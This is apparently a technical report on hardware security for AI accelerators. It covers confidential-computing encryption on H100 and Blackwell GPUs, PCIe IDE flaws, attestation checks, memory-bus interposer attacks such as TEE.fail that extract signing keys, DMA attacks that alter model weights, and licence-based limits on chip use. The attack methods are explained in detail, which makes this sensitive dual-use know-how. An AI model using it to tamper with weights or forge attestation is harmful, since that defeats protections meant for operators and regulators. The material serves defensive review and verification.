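The driver computes the shared secret by raising the device's number to the power a, and the device computes it by raising the driver's number to the power b. An interposer can read both numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a or b from them when p is large enough. Current systems generally use an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves, which works with shorter numbers.

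Without the signature, an interposer could agree on one key with the driver and another with the device, then decrypt, read and re-encrypt all traffic between them. The signature lets the driver detect this, because the device would not have signed the number the driver received.

Gu and colleagues found that an H100 derives 44 keys from one shared secret. Six protect communication with the GSP, and six protect messages to the decryption processor, SEC2. The other 32 are for the copy engines, which move data between host and GPU memory. Each direction uses different keys, so a sender won't accept its own message if an interposer sends it back.

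A session protects only against someone between its two ends. An owner who chooses the host's software controls one end and can read or change messages before they are encrypted. A limit on the owner's use of a chip therefore needs its own protection inside the accelerator.

### Encrypting and checking each message

The H100 and PCIe's own link encryption both use AES-GCM, a method that encrypts a message and produces an authentication tag for it. (This tag is unrelated to the one in a read request.) Let k be the shared key, n the number of the message and m its contents. The sender calculates

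s = stream(k, n)

c = m ⊕ s

t = tag(k, n, c).

Here, s is a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The sender transmits the encrypted message c and the tag t. The receiver recalculates the tag from k, c and its own count of n, and accepts the message only if the two tags match.

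Suppose a host sends messages to an accelerator and an interposer interferes with them. For simplicity, the accelerator in this example discards a bad message and waits for a correct one, though real systems may end the session instead.

| Message arriving | What the interposer did | Number the accelerator expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | Nothing | 1 | Tags match; accepted |
| Message 2 | Flipped one bit | 2 | Tags differ; rejected |
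| Message 2, sent again | Nothing | 2 | Tags match; accepted |
| Message 1 | Replayed a recording | 3 | Tags differ; rejected |

The second arrival fails because the tag depends on every bit of c, and the interposer can't calculate a new tag without k. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. Every bit of the fourth arrival is genuine, but it fails because the host calculated its tag with n = 1 and the accelerator checks it with n = 3. If the interposer drops a message or swaps two, the numbers also fail to match.

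The numbers must never repeat under one key. If two messages used the same n, they would have the same s, and an attacker could calculate

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and counter value, anyone who knows one message can work out the other. Repeating a counter value can also help an attacker forge authentication tags, so a device that resets its counter needs a new key. On the H100, each channel keeps a separate counter for each direction and increases it after each message.

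Encryption without the tag would hide the weights but let an attacker change them. If d has a 1 wherever the attacker flips a bit, the receiver decrypts the altered message to

(c ⊕ d) ⊕ s = m ⊕ d.

The same bits change in the original data. In a common 16-bit format, 0.5 is 0 01110 0000000000, where the five middle bits set the size. Flipping the first of these gives 0 11110 0000000000, which is 32,768. Most weights in a typical model are smaller than 1, and for nearly all of those this flip multiplies the weight by 65,536. The attacker needs to know where in the message a weight is, but not its value or the key.

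### Staging buffers and built-in link encryption

The host's TEE keeps devices from reading a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so an H100 can't fetch the weights from there. Instead, the driver encrypts them and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that both sides can reach. A copy engine then fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, checks it, and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. Results return the same way. An interposer and the host's operating system both see the encrypted version.

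This works with existing PCIe hardware, but it adds a copying step and uses processor time. NVIDIA also had to adapt each path between the driver and the GPU separately, so it's possible to miss something.

PCIe's own Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) uses hardware in the ports at each end of the link to encrypt the data in each packet, so driver developers don't have to decide which data to protect. IDE normally leaves packet headers readable, though it detects changes to them. If a switch connects the host to several devices, IDE can protect each section of the route separately or the whole route from end to end. When each section is protected separately, the switch decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, so an attacker who controls the switch can read it.

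IDE protects only the link, so a second protocol, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), controls which virtual machine can use a device and stops the host from changing the device's settings once it is in use. Trusted software on the host locks the device's configuration, checks its identity and firmware through SPDM, and passes the evidence to the customer's virtual machine. If the customer accepts the device, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. It marks the packets for these reads and writes as trusted, and the IOMMU hardware limits which memory each device can reach. With IDE and TDISP together, the host no longer needs staging buffers.

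Accelerators have been slow to adopt this. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver listed only staging buffers for both the H100's generation and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found staging buffers still in use on B200 accelerators in June 2026.

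### Three flaws in IDE

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, disclosed three weaknesses in the IDE specification. The Hacker News (2025) credits four Intel employees with finding them. The flaws are described in CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) and, in slightly more detail, in AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025):

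- **CVE-2025-9612:** An attacker may be able to reorder packets without detection, so the receiver processes out-of-date data. IDE keeps separate counters for writes, read requests and completions because PCIe allows some of these to overtake others. That is probably why the counters alone don't catch every change of order.
- **CVE-2025-9613:** A device that gives up waiting for a completion may reuse its tag. A late completion can then match the new request and deliver the wrong data.
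- **CVE-2025-9614:** When a device moves from one virtual machine to another, writes left over from the first may take effect in the second.

AMD gives each flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs privileged or physical access and the attack is difficult. But IDE is meant to stop attackers who have access to the link, so the low score shouldn't reassure a buyer who relies on IDE for that protection.

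AMD lists its EPYC 9005 server processors as possibly affected, and SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* adds certain Intel Xeon 6 models. CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA as not affected but gives no reason. The reason may be that NVIDIA's accelerators were still using staging buffers.

PCI-SIG published a correction to PCIe 6.0. It also drafted a change to the rules on packet order, which it plans to include in versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply the change to PCIe 5 devices, and PCI-SIG has updated its compliance tests. Server owners depend on their suppliers for the resulting firmware updates. The operating system may not detect an attack on the link, so an administrator has to check that the fix is installed.

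### NVLink and memory on Blackwell

A large model often runs across several accelerators, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink. On groups of H100s, NVIDIA leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, even in the confidential mode called Protected PCIe. Someone who tapped those connections could read data that the H100s had decrypted after receiving it over PCIe.

Blackwell adds NVLink encryption, which Asad and Grunseid measured in use on a server with eight B200s. With encryption on, the switches between the accelerators can't send one message to several of them at once, so some programs have to use a slower method.

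The evidence for memory encryption is weaker. Asad and Grunseid agree with *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell encrypts data in GPU memory, but they took the security of the system as given and measured only its speed. A buyer worried about memory probing should ask NVIDIA for documentation of how the encryption works.

### What the protection costs

The cost depends heavily on the software and the type of work.

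| Accelerators | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Running a language model | 4–8% |
| One H100 | Repeatedly swapping models in and out of memory | About 31–41% |
| One B200 | Running a language model with standard software | About 35–39% |
| One B200 | The same work with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | The same model | About 3% |
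| Eight B200s | Training language models | 10–13% |

The first row comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* and the second from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, both from 2025. The B200 figures are from Asad and Grunseid, who tested one server with confidential mode on and off. They work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, has a commercial interest in the result, though they also report the unfavourable figures.

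The software makes such a difference because confidential mode slows each command that tells the GPU to run a program. For a small program, the researchers found that sending the command took 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. In one test, producing the next piece of text for a batch of requests took 181 of these commands, and confidential mode increased the time for that step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, or 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence once and submitted it as a single command, confidential mode added only 4 per cent to the time.

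Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to the separate commands, but 181 commands at about 12 extra microseconds each account for only about 2,200 of the 3,700 extra microseconds. Something else must also slow down when commands arrive one at a time.

Encryption also slows large data transfers. Encrypted transfers to a B200 reach only about 10 gigabytes a second because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Filling the B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory therefore takes at least 18 seconds. This delay is negligible for a server that loads a model once and runs it for a week, but significant for one that swaps models every few minutes. In training, the slowdown comes from encrypting the constant traffic between GPUs.

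### What remains exposed on the H100

Gu and colleagues traced six paths between a confidential virtual machine and an H100, and examined what the driver left in unprotected host memory.

| Path | What the H100 protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, which an attacker may be able to change to repeat, skip or reorder commands |
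| Data transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing, which separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | The reports | A number that changes when an error occurs |
| Moving memory pages between host and GPU | Page-moving commands and their queues | Queue positions and completion signals in the channel that sets up the others |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands, against alteration | Contents of the commands, and the signals that report completion |
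| Users' programs, weights and prompts | Probably everything important | Unknown |

The last row matters most to someone protecting a model, but the researchers could not confirm it because the NVIDIA software involved is closed source. They saw the software obtain the right kinds of keys and call encryption functions, and inferred what it should encrypt. They found no leak of weights or prompts, but this is weaker evidence than confirming that both were always encrypted.

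SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so the completion signals it sends to the driver are unprotected. An attacker on the host might alter such a signal to make the driver treat an unfinished erasure as complete. The researchers did not demonstrate a working attack that uses any of these gaps. They tested older drivers (versions 550 and 570) and reported the gaps to NVIDIA, so later drivers may behave differently.

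The researchers also tested the H100's PCIe firewall, which is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent of the locations they read returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its registers do, and the researchers called on it to explain why these need to stay visible.

Even perfect encryption would not hide how much data crosses the link or when. A 140-gigabyte transfer as a model starts suggests that the model has about 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. If the host receives each piece of an answer as the model produces it, an observer can estimate the answer's length by counting the transfers. Operators could pad messages to a fixed size or send them at regular intervals, but both waste capacity. To counter the timing differences they measured, Gu and colleagues recommend making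 each operation take the same time or adding random variation.

Link encryption also ends at the processor and the accelerator. An interposer on the host's memory bus attacks a different set of wires.

### Attacks from a legitimate device

Network cards and storage drives need DMA to exchange data with the host's memory at a reasonable speed. If an attacker takes over such a device, encrypting its link doesn't stop it from making malicious writes to that memory, because the writes come from a genuine endpoint with valid keys.

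The IOMMU limits the damage. The operating system gives it a table of the memory that each device can use, and the IOMMU blocks access to the rest. A network card might be allowed to write to one buffer and nothing else. The IOMMU sets permissions by page, usually 4,096 bytes, so the card can also access other data on the same page as the buffer. The IOMMU identifies devices by a number in the packet header, which an interposer on an unprotected link could forge.

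Some servers run without this protection. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* relays a report on two research teams that attacked graphics cards from the A100's generation. Rowhammer attacks read certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. By flipping bits in the GPU's memory, the teams gained control of the host's memory as well. The attacks work only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default in firmware settings, according to the report.

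In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated how an attacker could change a model's answers through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. Scripps News carried CNN's report on the research. Eclypsium remotely altered one model's weights, which greatly increased the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would see nothing unusual.

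The attacker needs network access to the DPU or the server's BMC, and certain security settings must have been disabled. CNN doesn't name the settings, but an NVIDIA spokesperson said that strong memory access protections can block the attack, which suggests that the IOMMU is one of them. The spokesperson added that NVIDIA had found nothing in these "hypothetical scenarios" that the industry didn't already know. Eclypsium answered that the protections depend on how they "are configured and used".

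The two positions are compatible. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them and described the attacks as fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. The defence is also well known, but it doesn't protect a server where someone has disabled it to fix a problem or gain speed.

An attacker could also realistically start by taking over a DPU. Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium had already bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, installed malicious start-up software (a bootkit), and used the DPU to launch a DMA attack on the host. In *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov calls this malware the first known bootkit for a DPU.

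A confidential virtual machine should block this route to weights in its private memory, because the DPU has no permission to access that memory. But if the customer has used TDISP to accept the DPU as a trusted device, an attacker who later takes over the DPU could gain access too. The customer should trust as few devices as possible and have a reason for trusting each one.

### Confirming that the protection is on

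A reviewer should first check the accelerator's mode using a signed attestation report rather than tools on the host. An accelerator in a debug mode should fail this check.

Next, the reviewer tests whether the data is readable. On a test server, the reviewer loads a file containing a recognisable pattern in place of the weights, then records the PCIe traffic and the contents of the staging buffers. The pattern should appear when confidential mode is off, which shows that the recording works, and disappear when the mode is on. This test covers the path that Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect. The reviewer should repeat it with prompts and answers, since they may take a different route.

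To test integrity, the reviewer changes one bit of an encrypted message in a staging buffer and, in a separate test, replaces a message with an earlier one. The accelerator should reject both and report an error. If it processes the altered data, the link has no effective integrity check, even though it is encrypted.

If the server uses IDE, both ports should report an active encrypted connection, and the supplier should state in writing which firmware version fixes the flaws disclosed in December 2025. The reviewer should also interrupt the key exchange and check that the host then refuses to use the device. If the host falls back to an unencrypted link instead, an interposer can trigger this by dropping a few packets. NVLink needs its own check on any server with more than one accelerator.

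To test DMA protection, the reviewer should confirm that the IOMMU is on in both the firmware settings and the operating system, then check that a test device fails when it tries to read a page outside its permitted memory. Devices behind the same PCIe switch can sometimes exchange packets without going through the IOMMU, and operators of AI servers may allow this on purpose because it is faster. The reviewer should therefore repeat the test with the network card or DPU trying to reach an accelerator's memory, and ask for a list of every pair of devices that can communicate this way.

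## Verifying a device's signed report

A customer who rents an accelerator in a data centre can't attach test equipment to it, so they have to rely on its attestation report. A valid signature on that report doesn't prove that their work is protected. In October 2025, researchers passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential mode on a computer that was running its work without a trusted execution environment (TEE).

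### Checking an H100

On the H100, the verifier can be a program inside a confidential virtual machine on the host. These steps combine what Gu and colleagues observed with the usual exchange of a nonce:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for the key that signs its reports and one for the identity key in its fuses. NVIDIA's driver supplies three more, which connect the identity key to NVIDIA.
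2. The verifier replaces NVIDIA's root certificate, which ends the chain, with its own copy. Otherwise, a modified driver could supply a false chain ending in the attacker's root certificate.
3. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report that includes it, and the verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
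5. The verifier finds the driver and board firmware versions in the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. NVIDIA signs these files too, and the verifier checks them against another root certificate that it already holds.
6. The verifier compares the report's measurements with the reference values. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If the measurements match, the user can let the GPU start accepting work.

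The verifier downloads the reference values for the versions named in the report. An old version with a known flaw can therefore match its reference values as long as NVIDIA still publishes them, so the verifier also needs its own list of acceptable versions.

A mismatch doesn't always mean someone has tampered with the GPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns of a known problem where GPU attestation may fail because record 9 doesn't match, and says Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Ignoring that record in the meantime would be risky, because an attacker could then change whatever it measures without anyone noticing.

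A remote customer also has to check the virtual machine that contains the verifier, since that machine runs on someone else's server. The host processor's TEE provides a separate signed report for this. Asad and Grunseid describe a remote party checking a report from Intel's TEE together with one from a Blackwell GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both reports in one process for H100 and B200 accelerators.

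### What each field rules out

Suppose a company is about to send model weights to a rented accelerator. A well-designed report might contain the following, with invented values:

| Field | Value in the report | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The number the company has just sent | An old report |
| Chip identity | Accelerator 48213, with a valid certificate from its manufacturer | A counterfeit, or a genuine chip that the company didn't expect |
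| Firmware measurements | All match the manufacturer's values | Altered firmware at start-up |
| Firmware version | 9 | A version that the company knows to be flawed |
| Minimum version | 9 | A later return to version 8 |
| Debug state | Closed | A debug port that was open when the chip made the report |
| Confidential mode | On | Unencrypted traffic on the PCIe link |
| Connection key | A hash of the public key that the company will use to send the weights | Someone in the middle who passes on a genuine report and reads the weights |

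These conclusions hold only if the signing key is still secret and the firmware that fills in the fields is working correctly. Manufacturers decide which fields to include. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, can report the minimum version, but some accelerators may not. If a field is missing, the customer has to get the information another way or treat it as unknown.

The measurements usually describe the firmware as it was loaded at startup, so they can miss an attack like Jon Pry's on the CMP 170HX, which changed only working memory. A later report might not reveal it either.

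### Replaying an old report

An attacker can record a report while a server is in good condition, then tamper with the server and send the recording to the next customer. The signature is still valid because nobody has changed the report.

A nonce prevents this if the customer chooses it at random for each request and accepts it only once. With a 256-bit nonce, the chance that a recorded report contains the right one is negligible. The customer should also set a time limit, because an attacker could request a report with the customer's nonce, tamper with the server, and only then deliver the report.

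### Relaying a report from another machine

A nonce doesn't help if the attacker can pass it to a genuine machine elsewhere. That machine signs a new report containing the right nonce, and the attacker forwards the report to the customer as if it came from the attacker's computer.

The usual remedy is to include the connection's key in the report. The TEE creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. If K is the public key and H is a hash function, the TEE puts

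H(K)

in a part of the report that its software can fill in, and the customer accepts only a connection that uses K. An attacker can still forward the report but can't decrypt what the customer sends, because the private key never left the genuine machine.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how verification fails in designs that put only a nonce in the report. An attacker opens one connection to the genuine TEE and another to the customer, uses the report from the first to authenticate the second, and can then read the traffic on both.

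A report with the right connection key may still come from a genuine machine in an attacker's laboratory. As *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains, attestation confirms that a connection ends in a TEE on an authenticated platform, but gives no details of the platform's surroundings. The customer therefore also needs to check the chip's identity against a list of machines in places they trust.

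A server with a GPU produces two reports, which creates another opportunity for a relay. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the NVIDIA report inside the one from Intel's TEE. Intel's signature then covers both, which stops anyone from replacing the GPU report afterwards. However, the signature shows only that the virtual machine supplied the GPU report, so the customer still has to trust the software in the virtual machine to have obtained it from the GPU that will do the work.

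### Forging reports with an extracted key

An attacker who extracts a device's signing key can write a false report, include the customer's nonce and any connection key they like, and sign it, so they don't need to replay or relay a genuine one.

Attackers can sometimes extract keys without opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attacker uses a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the security processor, then exploits weak access controls on the fuses to read the secret from which the processor derives its attestation key. AMD's version-dependent keys presumably don't help against this attack, because they all derive from that secret.

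The manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but Sakurai notes that this may take time because someone first has to report the problem. Until then, checking the chip's identity helps. The manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, so a forger can't claim to be a different chip. A customer who accepts only listed chips will reject the forgery unless the key came from one of them. If the same identity appears on 500 servers at once, someone has probably extracted that chip's key.

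### TEE.fail

Intel has two TEEs for servers. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects individual programs in areas called enclaves, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects whole virtual machines. Both encrypt what they store in the server's memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked this encryption and AMD's SEV-SNP by placing an interposer between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD published notices about the attack on 28 October 2025.

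Chuang and colleagues' attack was the first of its kind on DDR5, the type of memory in recent servers. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had described an attack in 2020 that observed which memory addresses an enclave used. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for the equipment in that kind of attack. Their own equipment, which they bought second-hand and assembled with basic soldering tools, cost less than $1,000.

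The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The interposer could observe only one of the server's many memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. They also used the operating system to control when the protected program ran. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes, which presumably doesn't include building the device.

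The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic. If k is the processor's memory key, a the address and m the data, the processor stores

c = E(k, a, m).

As long as the key k stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext c. Someone observing the memory can't decrypt c, but can tell when a value repeats at that address. If they know some of the possible values, they can build a dictionary of the corresponding ciphertexts and use it to identify later ciphertexts that match. Encryption on the H100's PCIe link avoids this by including a message number that changes every time.

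This is enough to extract a signing key. Common signature programs choose a new secret number u for each signature and process it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, the program fetches an entry from a table it has just calculated. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 fetches cover a 256-bit u. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then matched the fetched values to the entries to recover u. Let h be the hash of the signed message, r and s the two numbers in the signature, and n a public constant. The private key d is then

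d = (s·u − h)/r mod n,

where dividing by r means multiplying by its inverse modulo n. One signature can therefore reveal the key.

The researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, from a fully patched Intel server that Intel's attestation listed as "UpToDate". With the key, they could certify their own signing keys and produce any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

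On AMD servers, they recovered signing keys belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not extract AMD's attestation key. Sakurai says Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. AMD's key is presumably better protected because the security processor handles it. However, an attacker could still steal the key that protects an AMD customer's connection and use it to pose as the virtual machine without forging a report.

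AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to stop the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it did not stop the interposer, which reads the data directly from the wires.

### The borrowed NVIDIA report

Chuang and colleagues then attacked dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They forged the Intel report and attached a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a language model front end, accepted the pair. Both then ran without TEE protection, although a user checking the attestation would have seen an H100-style confidential system.

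The borrowed NVIDIA report passed verification because nothing tied it to the virtual machine that presented it. The researchers didn't break into the GPU or extract its key. Putting the NVIDIA report inside the Intel one wouldn't have prevented the attack, since someone who can forge Intel reports can put any GPU report inside them.

Tying a GPU's report to one virtual machine would stop the borrowing. But an attacker could still attach a genuine GPU to a false virtual machine that they control, and the GPU would encrypt its results for the attacker. The customer can therefore rely on the GPU's report only if the host processor's report is also reliable.

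The attack is also cheap to repeat, because someone who has extracted one Intel key can forge reports for any number of servers. Equipment costing $1,000 works out to $1 per server across 1,000 servers, plus labour. The forged reports would all carry the same processor identity, so a customer who compares identities could notice.

Protecting attestation keys alone wouldn't have been enough. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose members all keep the same master key in SGX enclaves. They read one member's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. An AI company that gives every server the same key for decrypting model weights would be taking a similar risk.

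### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two other interposer attacks, both on older DDR4 memory, had appeared a few weeks earlier. One of them, WireTap, came from many of the same researchers as TEE.fail.

| Attack | Memory | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive: records encrypted data and builds a dictionary | Extracts SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active: makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Reads and changes SGX-protected memory |
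| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive: records encrypted data and builds a dictionary | Extracts Intel's certification key and program keys on AMD |

The Battering RAM interposer costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. The university's researchers had also used duplicate addresses in the 2024 attack BadRAM, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM gets past a start-up check for duplicate addresses.

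### Why Intel and AMD exclude these attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP isn't meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. Responding to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, Intel pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability.

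Chuang and colleagues don't dispute that the companies had stated these limits, but they object that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a valid report, and BuilderNet, a system that used TDX to handle millions of dollars a month, was vulnerable to a dishonest operator. The $1,000 interposer also disproves the argument, made by defenders of such systems, that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a laboratory. Schneier writes more bluntly that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

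This exclusion, like NVIDIA's exclusion of attacks on the chip's package, suits a cloud customer better than a government dealing with a dishonest owner, because the owner controls both the building and the operating system. Intel advises anyone relying on a report to understand how well the machine is physically protected.

### What has changed since

Preventing TEE.fail would require a different memory encryption engine. Intel told the researchers it can't change the existing engine with a microcode update. Older SGX processors for personal computers used encryption whose output changed with every write, but they protected only a small area of memory. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), deterministic encryption let server designs protect terabytes. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

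Newer Xeons offer a mode that adds integrity checks to encrypted memory. Intel recommends the mode as a defense against attacks that use duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. It is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, which reads memory without changing it.

Programs can protect particularly sensitive data themselves. According to a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's post, the researchers suggest storing a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data so that the encrypted blocks don't repeat. This doubles the memory the data needs, which may be acceptable for a key but hardly for a large model's weights.

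Most recent work is on establishing who controls a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft, sets out Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier compares the machine's identity in that statement with the identity in the machine's attestation evidence. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes the scheme as a response to physical attacks. Intel has released software for it, but the software supports only SGX and TDX.

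Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its chips and can revoke it without waiting for the manufacturer. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems. AMD already lets cloud companies use attestation keys that identify the company as well as the processor type.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead links a virtual machine's report to a Trusted Platform Module (a separate security chip or its software equivalent) that the data centre operator certifies. This adds complexity, and the module can have flaws of its own. That is a stronger objection than the delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds that Sakurai cites against the method, which hardly matters for a check at the start of a long job.

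All these methods rely on the organisation that signs the statement. If a cloud company guards its servers well, its signature gives a customer useful evidence. An owner trying to escape a usage limit can sign a perfectly accurate statement of ownership and still install an interposer. In that case somebody else has to vouch for the machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may visit a machine before adding it. (Location reports from the chips themselves are a separate method.)

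NVIDIA doesn't appear to have announced a hardware change in response to TEE.fail. Super Protocol (2026), a separate company, lists a new mode called Confidential Bare Metal for NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems and dates its announcement to 21 October 2026. In this mode, customers build and secure the host's operating system themselves, but that doesn't in itself protect the memory.

### Accelerator memory and the host processor

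Server memory comes on removable modules, so an attacker can insert a device between a module and its socket. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory has no socket and is inside the chip's package, which an attacker would have to open to reach it.

It is still unclear whether Blackwell also encrypts this memory. *C8s* (2026) describes encrypted GPU memory as part of confidential mode, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) states that weights are stored there in plaintext on both Blackwell and H100-generation GPUs, because encryption would slow every access.

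The weights pass through the host's memory before they reach the accelerator. The confidential virtual machine holds them, checks the GPU and agrees with it on the keys for the PCIe link. An attacker who forges the host's report therefore receives the weights directly from the customer, without having to open the GPU's package. For this reason, Gu and colleagues treat any compromise of the virtual machine as a compromise of the GPU's protection too.

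A usage limit enforced entirely inside the accelerator would be less exposed to tampering. If the accelerator signs its own report and a regulator checks that signature directly, the owner gains nothing by forging the host's report. The regulator would still have to confirm that the report came from the right accelerator.

### A verifier's checklist

Before sending weights or accepting a report as evidence, the verifier should:

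1. Create a new nonce for each request, and reject late answers and repeated ones.
2. Use its own copies of the root certificates and check the whole chain for revocation. If the revocation service doesn't answer, the verifier should refuse the device, because whoever controls the host may be blocking the connection.
3. Compare every measurement with the manufacturer's values, then apply its own list of acceptable versions.
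4. Confirm the minimum version, the debug state and the confidential mode.
5. Check the host processor's report as well as the accelerator's, and confirm that the measured software obtains the GPU report from the attached GPU.
6. Match the connection's key to the one in the report.
7. Look up both chips' identities in a list kept by someone with no reason to deceive, and investigate any identity that appears in two places.
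8. Find out who can physically reach the server and what independent evidence there is of how it is guarded.
9. Repeat the checks after every restart and at intervals during long jobs.

A tester should then confirm that the verifier refuses the device when given a saved report, a GPU report from a different server or a revoked certificate, and when the revocation service is blocked.

Some reports pass a signature check but prove too little:

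| Warning sign | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The supplier provides a saved report or a screenshot | The report may be old or come from another machine |
| The report confirms a genuine GPU but the customer has no list of expected chips | The GPU may be in an attacker's laboratory |
| Only the accelerator has provided a report | The virtual machine may have no protection |
| The report gives the running version but no minimum | The operator may be able to install older firmware later |
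| The supplier cites an "UpToDate" status as evidence against physical attacks | The Intel server in the TEE.fail attack had the same status |
| The owner under investigation signed the only statement about who controls the machine | The owner may have tampered with it |

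## Limiting a chip's use with signed licences and location reports

A government can learn from a signed report that an accelerator is running the right firmware, but the report doesn't let it stop the chip if the owner breaks the conditions of sale. Petrie's 2024 Offline Licensing design, which builds on earlier proposals from CNAS and RAND, is meant to provide that control. The chip stops working unless its owner keeps supplying usage licences. The owner can carry these to the machine by hand, so the machine never has to go online.

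### The licence and the meter

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file containing one chip's identity, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the clock that paces the chip's work. Petrie chose cycles because they closely track running time and every AI chip can count them. A cycle count doesn't measure how much work the chip does in each cycle, but the design is only meant to switch chips on or off.

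After secure boot, the firmware follows these steps:

1. It looks in memory for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip identity, a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example) and a number higher than any licence used before.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip asks for one and does no computation.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the licence number, then adds the allowance to a meter.
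4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner can't replace it without breaking the manufacturer's signature.

### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, that gives

10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days.

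The chip also has to record each used licence, preferably in spare fuses. If it has 64 and burns one for each licence, they last

64 × 7.7 ≈ 494 days, or about 16 months.

For the same 64 fuses to last five years, each licence has to cover about 28.5 days, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

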